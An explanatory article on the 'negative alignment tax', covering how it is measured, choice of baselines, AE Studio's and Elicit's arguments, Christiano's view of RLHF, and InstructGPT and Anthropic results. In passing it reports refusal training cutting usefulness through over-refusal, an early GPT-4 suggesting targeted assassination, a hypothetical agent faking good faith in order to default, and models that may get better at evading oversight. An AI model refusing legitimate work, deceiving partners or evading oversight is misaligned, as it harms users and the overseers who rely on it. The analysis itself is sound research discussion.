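# The negative alignment tax: whether making AI safer also makes it more useful

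## What an alignment tax is and when it counts as negative

An alignment tax, also called a safety tax, is what developers give up to align an AI system, compared with an alternative system that lacks the same alignment work. "Aligned" means, roughly, that the system does what its developers and users intend and avoids harming other people. The tax can be money, but researchers more often use the term for lost performance, extra computing power or extra time. The tax is negative if the aligned system turns out to be more capable or more valuable than the alternative.

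The alignment tax ordinarily ranges between two extremes. With "no tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance, so a developer has no reason to release the unaligned version. With "max tax", alignment destroys all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Most people who use the concept expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes. A negative tax falls outside this range. In that case alignment makes the system a better product, so even a developer who cared nothing for safety would want to align it.

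### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

Most measurements of the tax concern language models, which developers train in stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns to predict how text continues. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with five more of the same kind instead of answering it.

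Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgments of the model's outputs to reward the kinds they prefer and penalise the others. The same methods can teach a model to follow instructions or to decline harmful requests. One round of training often does both, which makes the tax hard to measure.

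A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. Such reasoning takes more computation when the model is used, a stage engineers call inference.

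### The tax as a difference between two scores

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early, simple test for an alignment tax, run at Anthropic. The paper raised the general worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. The researchers' alignment method was only a prompt, 4,600 words of sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they tested models with and without it. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made small models worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. The paper headed this section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so the idea that the tax could be negative is not new. It also warned that methods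 more intensive than a prompt, which is about the mildest intervention available, might still reduce performance.

The calculation behind such tests is a subtraction:

$$\text{tax} = \text{score of the comparison model} - \text{score of the aligned model}$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the alignment tax as $\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$, where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are a model's parameters before and after safety training, and $\Phi$ is its score on a set of general tests. The tax is positive if safety training lowered the score and negative if it raised it.

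Their paper also offers an explanation of where the tax comes from. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each of which moves against the gradient, the direction in which some measure of error rises fastest. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error on a general skill such as coding, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the error on safety examples. A step of safety training with step size $\eta$ then changes the coding error by about $-\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$, where the angle brackets measure how far the two gradients point the same way. If they point in opposing directions, coding gets worse as safety improves. If they are perpendicular, coding doesn't change, to a first approximation. If they point in similar directions, the step improves both, so the tax on that step is negative.

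Sun and colleagues focus on cases where safety training harms general skills. Their method removes the part of each safety update that lies along the gradients of a few general skills. It therefore aims for a tax near zero, and also removes any improvement the update would have made along those directions. They note that this interference is only one source of the tax, since badly calibrated refusals, poor data and benchmark quirks can also lower scores.

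Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before that training, and counts no tax if performance holds steady or rises. Other writers call such a rise a negative tax. The disagreement is about words, but it affects averages across benchmarks. An average that counts every loss but sets every gain to zero will show a positive tax even if the gains are larger than the losses.

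### Leike's three taxes and the price in computing power

A difference in scores leaves out what the developer spent on producing the aligned model. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led the safety team at OpenAI, splits the total accordingly:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, such as researchers' time, computing costs and pay for the people who give feedback.
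- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike gives rough figures for the last two from OpenAI, where he worked. He guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost about 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost, and he thought most of that expense did not depend on the model's size. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect this time saving to continue indefinitely, because developers would need different techniques once models did work that people struggle to evaluate, and the infrastructure for those techniques was still being built.

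Alignment work always takes labour and time, so the claim that a tax is negative is usually a claim about performance alone. For the tax to be negative overall, the gain in performance has to be worth more than the labour and the delay.

Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute needed to recover it. If the aligned model needs T% more compute to match the unaligned model on some capability, the tax on that capability is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and some procedure keeps the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%.

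Leike's other example contains a slip. If the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, he multiplies 4 by 10% and prints a tax of 40%. A reader who commented on the forum post *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out that the answer should be 30%. The model spends four units of computation on a tenth of the tasks and one unit on the rest, so the average is

$$4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 1.3$$

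units per task, against 1 before. The 40% includes the one answer per task that the developer would have paid for anyway.

The conversion also works for gains. If an unaligned model needs best-of-4 to match what an aligned model does in one attempt, the aligned model needs a quarter of the computation and its tax is minus 75%. The scale is asymmetric, since a saving cannot exceed 100% while a loss has no upper limit. The conversion fails when extra computation cannot recover the lost performance. If a model declines a legitimate request every time, more attempts do not help, and no finite percentage describes the loss.

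The tax a developer can bear depends on what the system is for. Leike thinks that 10% might already be prohibitive in a competitive market. He then considers AI systems that do alignment research, which don't have to compete for customers. Suppose the computation for that research would cost 1% of the budget for developing the next generation of models. A 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept if the tax doesn't keep growing with each generation.

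### The sign depends on the baseline

All of these calculations compare a model with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can decide whether the tax is positive or negative. In an invented example, a base model scores 40 on a test of useful work. A version of it trained only to be helpful scores 80. Another version, trained both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, scores 76 because it also refuses a few legitimate requests.

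Against the base model, the version that helps and refuses has a tax of 40 − 76 = −36. Against the version that only helps, its tax is 80 − 76 = +4. Both figures are correct, and simple arithmetic connects them:

$$-36 = (40 - 80) + (80 - 76) = -40 + 4$$

Training for helpfulness raised the model's score by 40 points, and refusal training then lowered it by 4. Someone who reports only the total can truthfully say that the safer model is far more useful than the base model, but listeners may wrongly conclude that refusal training helped. A company selling an assistant would do the helpfulness training anyway, so the relevant number for its decision about refusals is the marginal tax of +4. The marginal tax is the usefulness lost to the next piece of safety work, rather than to all of it together.

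Another baseline is the model the developer could have built with the same money. If spending the refusal budget on more helpfulness training would have raised the score to 83, the tax against that baseline is 7. A safety technique can therefore raise a model's score and still impose a tax by this measure, if the same effort would have raised the score further elsewhere.

Published work also uses different baselines, as the example does. Sun and colleagues' formula uses a pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. Their results therefore cover only the later step, from 80 to 76 in the example, and not the earlier gain. *Safety Tax* (2025) trains a model in two stages. Reasoning training makes the model better at reasoning but less safe, and safety training then restores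 its safety but weakens its reasoning somewhat. The paper counts the change in the second stage as the tax. If it had compared the finished model with the original model, it might have found a negative tax, because the comparison would have included the gains from reasoning training.

Even with the baseline fixed, how the tester gets answers from the models can change whether the tax comes out positive or negative. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares instruction-tuned and base models on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the instruction-tuned models did better than their base models when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. Without examples they did worse, by 32.7% for LLaMA3-70B and 31.2% for Kimi-K2. Part of that gap may be due to the decoding method, because the base models' possible continuations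 were searched for ones with reasoning in them, while the instruction-tuned models just answered repeatedly.

A similar difficulty affects large negative taxes. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, includes a comparison of base models with trained ones. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.14%, mainly because it did not produce answers in the strict format that the benchmark requires. Almost any trained assistant would beat that, and the resulting "negative tax" would mostly measure whether a model can fill in a form. The base version of Qwen3-8B had no such trouble. It averaged 61.10% against 63.62% for its trained counterpart, a tax of about minus 2.5 points, and in one of the benchmark's settings it won by 83.08% to 60.29%. (*LiveFact* uses "alignment tax" for the penalty that a model suffers when it lacks instruction training, which is close to the reverse of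 the usual meaning.)

One remedy is to adapt the base model to the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this with a short round of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuned models led the base models by 27.07% on average in direct testing, but only by a small margin after the adaptation. Some models kept their lead, notably those trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. "Alignment" in the title means alignment to a task, so the paper doesn't test safety training. But it suggests that comparisons with an unadapted base model overstate how much ability the later training added.

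Formatting can also make a tax look worse than it is. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a small model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The model's capabilities seemed to collapse when the scorer required exact matches. A scorer that allowed for differences in formatting showed no collapse, but it did show a real loss that varied from task to task. The paper also warns against reading "no significant difference" as "no tax", because an experiment with too little data will miss a real drop. It instead uses equivalence tests, which check whether the data confine the difference within a margin fixed in advance.

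Askell and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2021. On Lambada, formatting details changed the scores much more than the alignment prompt did. A tax of one or two points, positive or negative, means little until the tester has ruled out such effects.

### Three quantities that share the name

The formulas so far compare existing models, but much of the interest in alignment taxes comes from a larger worry about transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In an online discussion of negative alignment taxes, one commenter distinguished three quantities that people call an "alignment tax".

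The nearest-system gap is the difference in difficulty between building the technologically closest safe transformative AI and building the closest dangerous one. The expected gap covers the systems people are likely to build. It is how much harder they are to build, on average, if they have to be safe than if they may be either safe or dangerous. The usefulness cost is how much, on average, alignment work reduces the capability or usefulness of AI. Benchmark comparisons of an aligned model with an unaligned one give evidence about the usefulness cost.

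Some other definitions are close to one of these. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* counts something as a tax if a company expects it to help align transformative AI and it lowers the company's net earnings over the next 3–12 months; an "alignment windfall" is the opposite. This is a usefulness cost measured in money. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most* measures the tax as the number of years humanity would need to build aligned artificial general intelligence if it waited until it had high confidence, which is closer to the expected gap. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term differently, to mean how training a model towards one value shifts its behaviour on others.

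The loss of usefulness can be negative while both gaps stay positive. As another invented example, suppose the nearest dangerous system is 10 years of work away and the nearest safe one is 15, so the nearest-system gap is 5 years. If developers who are free to build either kind would build the dangerous one 80% of the time, their expected effort is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 years. If the system has to be safe, the effort is 15 years, so the expected gap is 4 years.

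Suppose alignment researchers invent a training method that makes today's assistants more reliable and easier to direct. Customers pay more for them, so the usefulness cost is negative. Engineers everywhere also use the better assistants to speed up their own work, which shortens both routes by two years and leaves the dangerous system 8 years away and the safe one 13. The nearest-system gap is still 5 years and the expected gap 4, but everyone has less time before either system arrives. If the method helps the dangerous route more, so that it takes 6 years while the safe route takes 13, the nearest-system gap grows to 7 years and the expected gap to 5.6.

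Proponents of negative taxes in that discussion accepted the point. They replied that they hoped for a narrower class of techniques that improve capability and alignment together, and so draw developers away from methods that would bring similar capability gains without the alignment. In the example, such a technique might shorten the safe route from 15 years to 12 and leave the dangerous one at 10, which would shrink the nearest-system gap from 5 years to 2. The gap would turn negative only if the safe route fell below 10 years, and a higher score for today's aligned models is not enough to show that this has happened.

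## The argument that safety work can pay for itself

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, distinguishes two ways of dealing with an alignment tax, according to *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align. If researchers could reduce the tax below zero, developers would not need to be persuaded.

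AE Studio, a company with an alignment research programme, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) that this is a plausible aim. Its researchers think the economic pull towards more powerful AI is too strong to resist, so a safety technique has better prospects if it also makes AI more capable. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Some techniques make AI systems both safer and more valuable than the alternatives.
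2. Developers adopt these techniques without anyone forcing them to.
3. Adoption displaces more dangerous ways of reaching the same capabilities.
4. The safety gained protects against the failures that matter most.

If all four hold, the risk from AI falls without any agreement among competitors. Experiments can test whether a technique improves both safety and value, and companies' behaviour shows which techniques they adopt. Evidence can also bear on whether the safety gained extends to catastrophic failures, but this is harder to settle because such failures are rare or have not happened yet. Displacement depends largely on how techniques fit together, so reasoning alone is more useful for assessing it.

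AE Studio's main example is RLHF, which made models' outputs less toxic and dangerous. All the leading developers adopted it to some degree, and AE Studio believes they did so because they could not compete without it. The post also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence for rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, although a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

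AE Studio called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and acknowledged that robust techniques of this kind did not yet exist. It also warned of "safetywashing", or presenting capability gains as safety gains. It did not claim that trade-offs would disappear. A technique that improved both capability and alignment might still leave developers to choose between a little more of one or the other.

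### Alignment windfalls and the clean-energy analogy

Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, presents a similar argument in *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*. Windfalls are investments in alignment that also raise a company's earnings in the short term. Elicit's candidate is factored cognition, which means splitting a hard problem into small tasks that people can supervise, solving each one separately and combining the results. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the claims they take from it, so they pay partly for a process they can check.

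Elicit's version of the argument relies less on companies adopting safer methods on their own. Companies can only pursue windfalls they know about, and startups mostly plan a month or two ahead. A company that finds a windfall also has a reason to keep it secret, which would leave its competitors' systems as unsafe as before. Elicit therefore wants researchers to find and publicise windfalls, and it sees a role for regulation that makes unaligned systems more expensive.

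AE Studio compares its proposal to differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. The two only partly overlap, because Bostrom's idea is about which technologies arrive first, and a technique with a negative alignment tax can speed up dangerous systems as much as safe ones.

In February 2025, AE Studio made its case to American policymakers in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. The price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and many places now choose clean energy because it is cheaper. AE Studio hopes investment in alignment will have a similar effect. It proposes computing credits, grants and preferential government contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods. It would also require computing facilities on federal land to reserve some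 capacity for alignment research that doesn't hold back capabilities. These proposals are in slight tension with the claim that safety pays for itself, but AE Studio argues that early support brings down costs that are high at first, as it did for solar.

The essay lists ten papers as evidence that alignment is a competitive advantage, but they vary in how well they support the claim. One describes a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, more honest and less harmful, which is the kind of result the claim needs. Four others mainly concern mathematics, commonsense or planning problems. They show that checking, criticising or refining answers makes models more accurate, but the essay's summaries mention no test of whether the models became less dangerous. Another paper describes averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF to limit the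 capabilities lost in training. This reduces a positive alignment tax, which is only weak evidence that the tax can be negative.

The clean-energy essay concedes in a footnote that such methods are highly unlikely to be enough to align superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may get better at evading oversight. A reworked version, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, omits this caveat. It compares alignment to the F-16 instead of solar power. Military leaders first dismissed the fighter's lightweight design as naive, but air forces around the world later bought it for its performance. By August 2026 AE Studio was describing alignment as a national asset, on the grounds that unpredictable AI is unacceptable in national security or critical infrastructure.

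One reader of the clean-energy essay asked whether a government could tell real alignment research from capabilities research that companies had relabelled to get subsidies. Techniques with a negative tax make this especially hard because they also improve capabilities. An official would have to judge the safety benefit separately, and the company applying for the subsidy would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

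### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio's interest in the subject grew partly out of a survey. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the online forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer.

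About 70% of respondents disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals". The respondents had expected their colleagues to see the two kinds of work as much less compatible.

A commenter on AE Studio's post objected that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" implies no overlap. Someone very worried about speeding up AI could still disagree with both. Given that wording, perhaps the more surprising result is that 30–35% of respondents did not disagree.

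The answers are also weak evidence for negative taxes, since a researcher could reject both statements and still believe that every alignment technique imposes some tax. Berg and colleagues interpreted the answers differently, suggesting that respondents thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research was unlikely to add much to the pace. This would fit with their finding that roughly two-thirds of the researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. The survey is better evidence against a taboo on research that might advance capabilities than evidence that safety work makes AI more useful.

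### Whether adoption displaces more dangerous methods

The solar analogy relies on the fact that solar power can replace coal power. RLHF makes a model that developers have already pre-trained more valuable, so it doesn't replace pre-training in the same way. It is more like a filter that cleans a coal plant's smoke and also raises its output. Plant owners would gladly install such a filter, and some might then build more coal plants.

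RLHF partly displaced other ways of turning a base model into an assistant, chiefly imitation learning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) considered whether RLHF is more dangerous than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful. He thought it probably isn't, though he was uncertain, and he suspected that the difference was small. If he is right, the imitation learning that developers gave up for RLHF was not much more dangerous.

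A safer technique displaces something riskier only if it gives developers a reason to do less of the riskier thing. Suppose a safer technique adds 10 points to a model's performance and training a much larger model adds another 10. A developer who can do both gets 20 points and has no reason to give up the larger model. But if the two gains overlap, so that doing both adds only 11 points, the developer may decide the larger model isn't worth the expense.

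Factored cognition is a more promising candidate, because Elicit presents it as an alternative to ever larger models. It keeps each component model small and each task easy to supervise. But a developer could also split up a problem and give the pieces to very large models, gaining from both decomposition and scale. Pre-training runs are still enormous, so any shift away from scaling has been limited.

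A commenter on AE Studio's post suggested training models on large synthetic datasets that demonstrate human values or show powerful AI systems obeying people. Developers already want synthetic data to improve capabilities, so they might adopt the idea out of self-interest. Such data could replace some of the ordinary text that would otherwise shape a model's behaviour. But a developer could use the same methods to generate only mathematics and code, and gain capability without the examples of good conduct.

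More ambitiously, AE Studio hopes for systems whose basic design takes other agents' interests into account. If a system's competence depended on that concern for others, removing the concern would make it a worse product, so the safer design would fully displace the unsafe one. No one has yet shown that such a design works in frontier systems. More modest evidence would also support the argument, such as a developer cutting back on a riskier training method after adopting a safer one.

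### Techniques that can serve either end

The first objection to AE Studio's post also concerned whether developers can separate the safe part of a technique from the profitable part. The commenter disliked calling the tax on a whole technique negative, and gave the example of a script that makes an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent consider whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it will hurt anyone. Once the script exists, adding the question about harm takes almost no extra work. But answering it still takes the agent a little more time, so the tax on that use of the technique is small and positive.

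AE Studio accepted the point for techniques that developers can use to improve either alignment or capability. It replied that other techniques inherently improve both, and that RLHF was the best example.

The commenter had already suggested testing this by having a developer tell the people rating a model's answers to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. If RLHF inherently served both safety and capability, the model should become less capable. The commenter expected it to become more capable, if anything. *Discovering alignment windfalls* describes a similar real system, an early, "purely helpful" version of GPT-4, which the volunteer tester Nathan Labenz found "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. A model could evidently be very helpful without being harmless, which suggests that RLHF is one of the techniques developers can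 use for either goal.

AE Studio answered that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than refusals. That is true, but the comparison covers all the training that separates the two models, and refusal training alone could still make a model less useful. Another commenter made this point and added that the rest of that training, which teaches a model to answer questions, arguably makes it more dangerous.

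Refusals may still be worth money. Elicit counts RLHF as a windfall partly because releasing the amoral GPT-4 would have been a liability for OpenAI. In that case, harmlessness pays because the public, customers and courts punish companies for harmful models, so it pays only for the kinds of harm they notice.

### An agent with two goals

Another commenter thought a negative tax was impossible for sufficiently advanced agents. An agent that pursues goal A, the commenter argued, will do worse at A if it must also serve goal B. A little mathematics shows why. Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans available to the agent, $\Pi_B$ the plans among them that are acceptable by the standards of B, and $A(\pi)$ how well a plan $\pi$ achieves A. Every plan in $\Pi_B$ is also in $\Pi$, so

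$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_B} A(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} A(\pi).$$

The best acceptable plan can equal the best plan overall but never beat it. The tax, measured by A, is therefore zero or positive.

AE Studio replied that engineers should make B one of the agent's own goals. This would improve safety by giving the agent less reason to resist serving B. But the inequality still holds, because an agent that cares about both goals can't do better at A than the best plan for A alone. The agent with both goals would score higher on A and B combined, but only because that score counts alignment as part of performance.

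AE Studio's reply also included a more promising idea, that concern for others may be a foundation for social skills an agent needs. The inequality assumes that both agents have the same plans available and always find the best one, which may not be true of real agents. In a hypothetical example, two AI agents buy supplies for a company. Suppliers trust one to keep its word and offer it credit, but make the other pay in advance. The trusted agent has options that the other lacks, so it may do better even at saving money.

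This advantage depends on whether the suppliers can tell which agent is trustworthy. An agent that faked good faith convincingly would get the same credit and could still default whenever defaulting was profitable. A similar problem affects the abilities AE Studio hopes to build into AI, which include empathy and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Theory of mind makes an agent better at cooperating, but a fraudster needs it too. The objection therefore allows for a negative tax in real systems that have limited abilities and partners who can judge their trustworthiness. It is much stronger against AE Studio's "best imaginable case", a technique that eliminates existential risk and is also indispensable to anyone who wants to build the most capable AI.

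### Whether more valuable AI arrives sooner

A technique that makes each model safer could still raise the overall risk if it speeds up the development of more powerful models. One commenter on AE Studio's post made this case against RLHF, arguing that it makes AI more profitable and so encourages companies to build more of it before anyone knows how to align it. As an example, the commenter said developers could use RLHF to train either a model that removes spambots or spambots that sound human and sell more products, and thought the spambots were easier to make. On this view, a model's polite behaviour is a poor measure of RLHF's effect on society.

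AE Studio replied that companies are pushing ahead with more powerful AI anyway, and that without techniques such as RLHF, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. This reply depends on how much RLHF speeds up AI development. If more powerful AI would arrive at nearly the same time without RLHF, any safety it adds is close to a pure gain.

Christiano made the most detailed case that RLHF had sped up AI progress only slightly. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, so he was assessing his own work. He argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well, that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, and that others would have developed it once it mattered more. In a footnote he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a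 few days closer.

He also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much useful time. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster when they discovered their mistake. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers could directly study systems that were close to being dangerous.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The critic said this success had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and compared the effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on examples of good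 dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. One participant in the exchange guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which would make $10 billion about 2–5% of that total.

Whether a safety technique is worth having can depend on how much it speeds up the arrival of transformative AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A technique that brings transformative AI forward by a week would then add about 0.02 points of risk, which even a modest safety benefit would outweigh. A technique that brings it forward by a year would add a full point, so it would have to make the resulting systems considerably safer to be worth having.

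Christiano's defence of RLHF is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's use of RLHF as an example of a negative tax. If imitation learning worked nearly as well, RLHF added little value over it, and the tax relative to imitation learning was at most slightly negative. If companies could not have competed without RLHF, the tax was strongly negative, but RLHF also probably did more to speed up AI. Both accounts might be right about different periods, since Christiano expected RLHF to become more commercially important over time. But the commercial value that makes a technique spread without coordination also attracts more investment in AI, so a technique with a large negative tax needs a large safety benefit to offset that effect.

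Christiano valued RLHF for reasons that don't depend on a negative tax. He thought researchers had to try basic solutions before they could make progress on harder problems. RLHF also shares many components with more advanced proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that people can judge difficult questions. But he rejected the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to justify each project by the important failures it would help prevent.

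## Training models to follow instructions and to refuse

RLHF, AE Studio's best example of a negative alignment tax, usually teaches a model both to do what people ask and to decline harmful requests. A large gain from the first can hide a loss from the second, as it did for the invented model whose score rose from 40 to 80 and then fell to 76.

The prompt experiments that Askell and colleagues ran in 2021 mostly concern following instructions. Their prompt helped the larger models write code and slightly lowered performance on Lambada, but none of its 14 sample conversations showed an assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. The prompt still made the models somewhat more cautious. They wrote less toxic continuations of toxic passages, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This caution came with little loss of performance, but it is weak evidence of how much performance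 a model would lose if it were trained to refuse reliably.

### How InstructGPT learned to follow instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT comes closer to a test of instruction-following alone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they built it from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote examples of good answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts.
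2. The labellers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000. A separate reward model learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000. The reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, $r(x,y)$. The difference between two answers' numbers determines the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first:

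$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the numbers are equal, the chance is 50%. If the first is higher by 2, it is about 88%.

In the third step, training tries to raise the average value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model from the first step would have given it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

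Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. For OpenAI's customers, this training was a better investment than building a much larger model.

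The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. They ran this check because customers had written many of the original prompts for a model that follows instructions, which might have favoured InstructGPT.

The same training lowered the model's scores on some standard tests: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most sensible continuation of a passage; and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

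To remedy this, they added a third term to the training objective, $\gamma \log \pi(x)$, averaged over passages $x$ from GPT-3's original training text. This term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary writing well. It reduced the drops in score on every test, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty $\beta$ instead lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

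Whether InstructGPT's tax was negative depends on which tasks count. Classification and question answering, which dominate the standard tests, made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The tax would have been strongly negative for a company selling a writing assistant and slightly positive for one that only translated French. Labellers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test-style tasks with instructions. They preferred InstructGPT to each version nearly 80% of the time, so training on academic tasks was a poor substitute for training on what customers wanted.

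### Obedience and misuse

During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful. They left it to later work to determine when a model should refuse. InstructGPT is therefore a good case for studying how instruction-following affects safety without any refusal training.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instructions. Both models continued passages from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no such instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

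The more useful model was also safer for well-meaning users, because it invented fewer facts and was polite when asked. But it was more useful to malicious users too. GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked, which gave some accidental protection that the new training removed. AE Studio's first premise, that a technique makes AI both safer and more valuable, holds here only if the people giving the instructions mean no harm.

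Ouyang and colleagues described this obedience as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. They also saw that refusal would be hard to get right, because toxic text has legitimate uses, such as training a filter to detect toxicity. It isn't always clear from a request how someone will use the result.

### Adding harmlessness

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which studied both jobs together. They collected two separate sets of human judgments. For helpfulness, people asked the models for help with ordinary writing and questions and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, people tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Training then steered the model away from the responses chosen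 as more harmful.

The researchers asked whether such training would damage a model's abilities. For large models, their answer was "an almost-categorical no." On tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after training than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about equally well when it did. Examples show a raw model what kind of answer the tester wants, and so does assistant training. The pattern suggests that the training made existing abilities easier to use, without adding or destroying much. Smaller models got worse, and Bai and colleagues called these losses severe alignment taxes. They warned that studying only small models could lead researchers to the wrong conclusions, but noted that their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so may have suited the large models best.

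Coding followed the same pattern. The researchers gave the ordinary conversational training, which included hardly any code, to models already specialised in Python. The large models became better at a standard programming test and the small ones became worse. The researchers presumed the large models had improved at following instructions in general.

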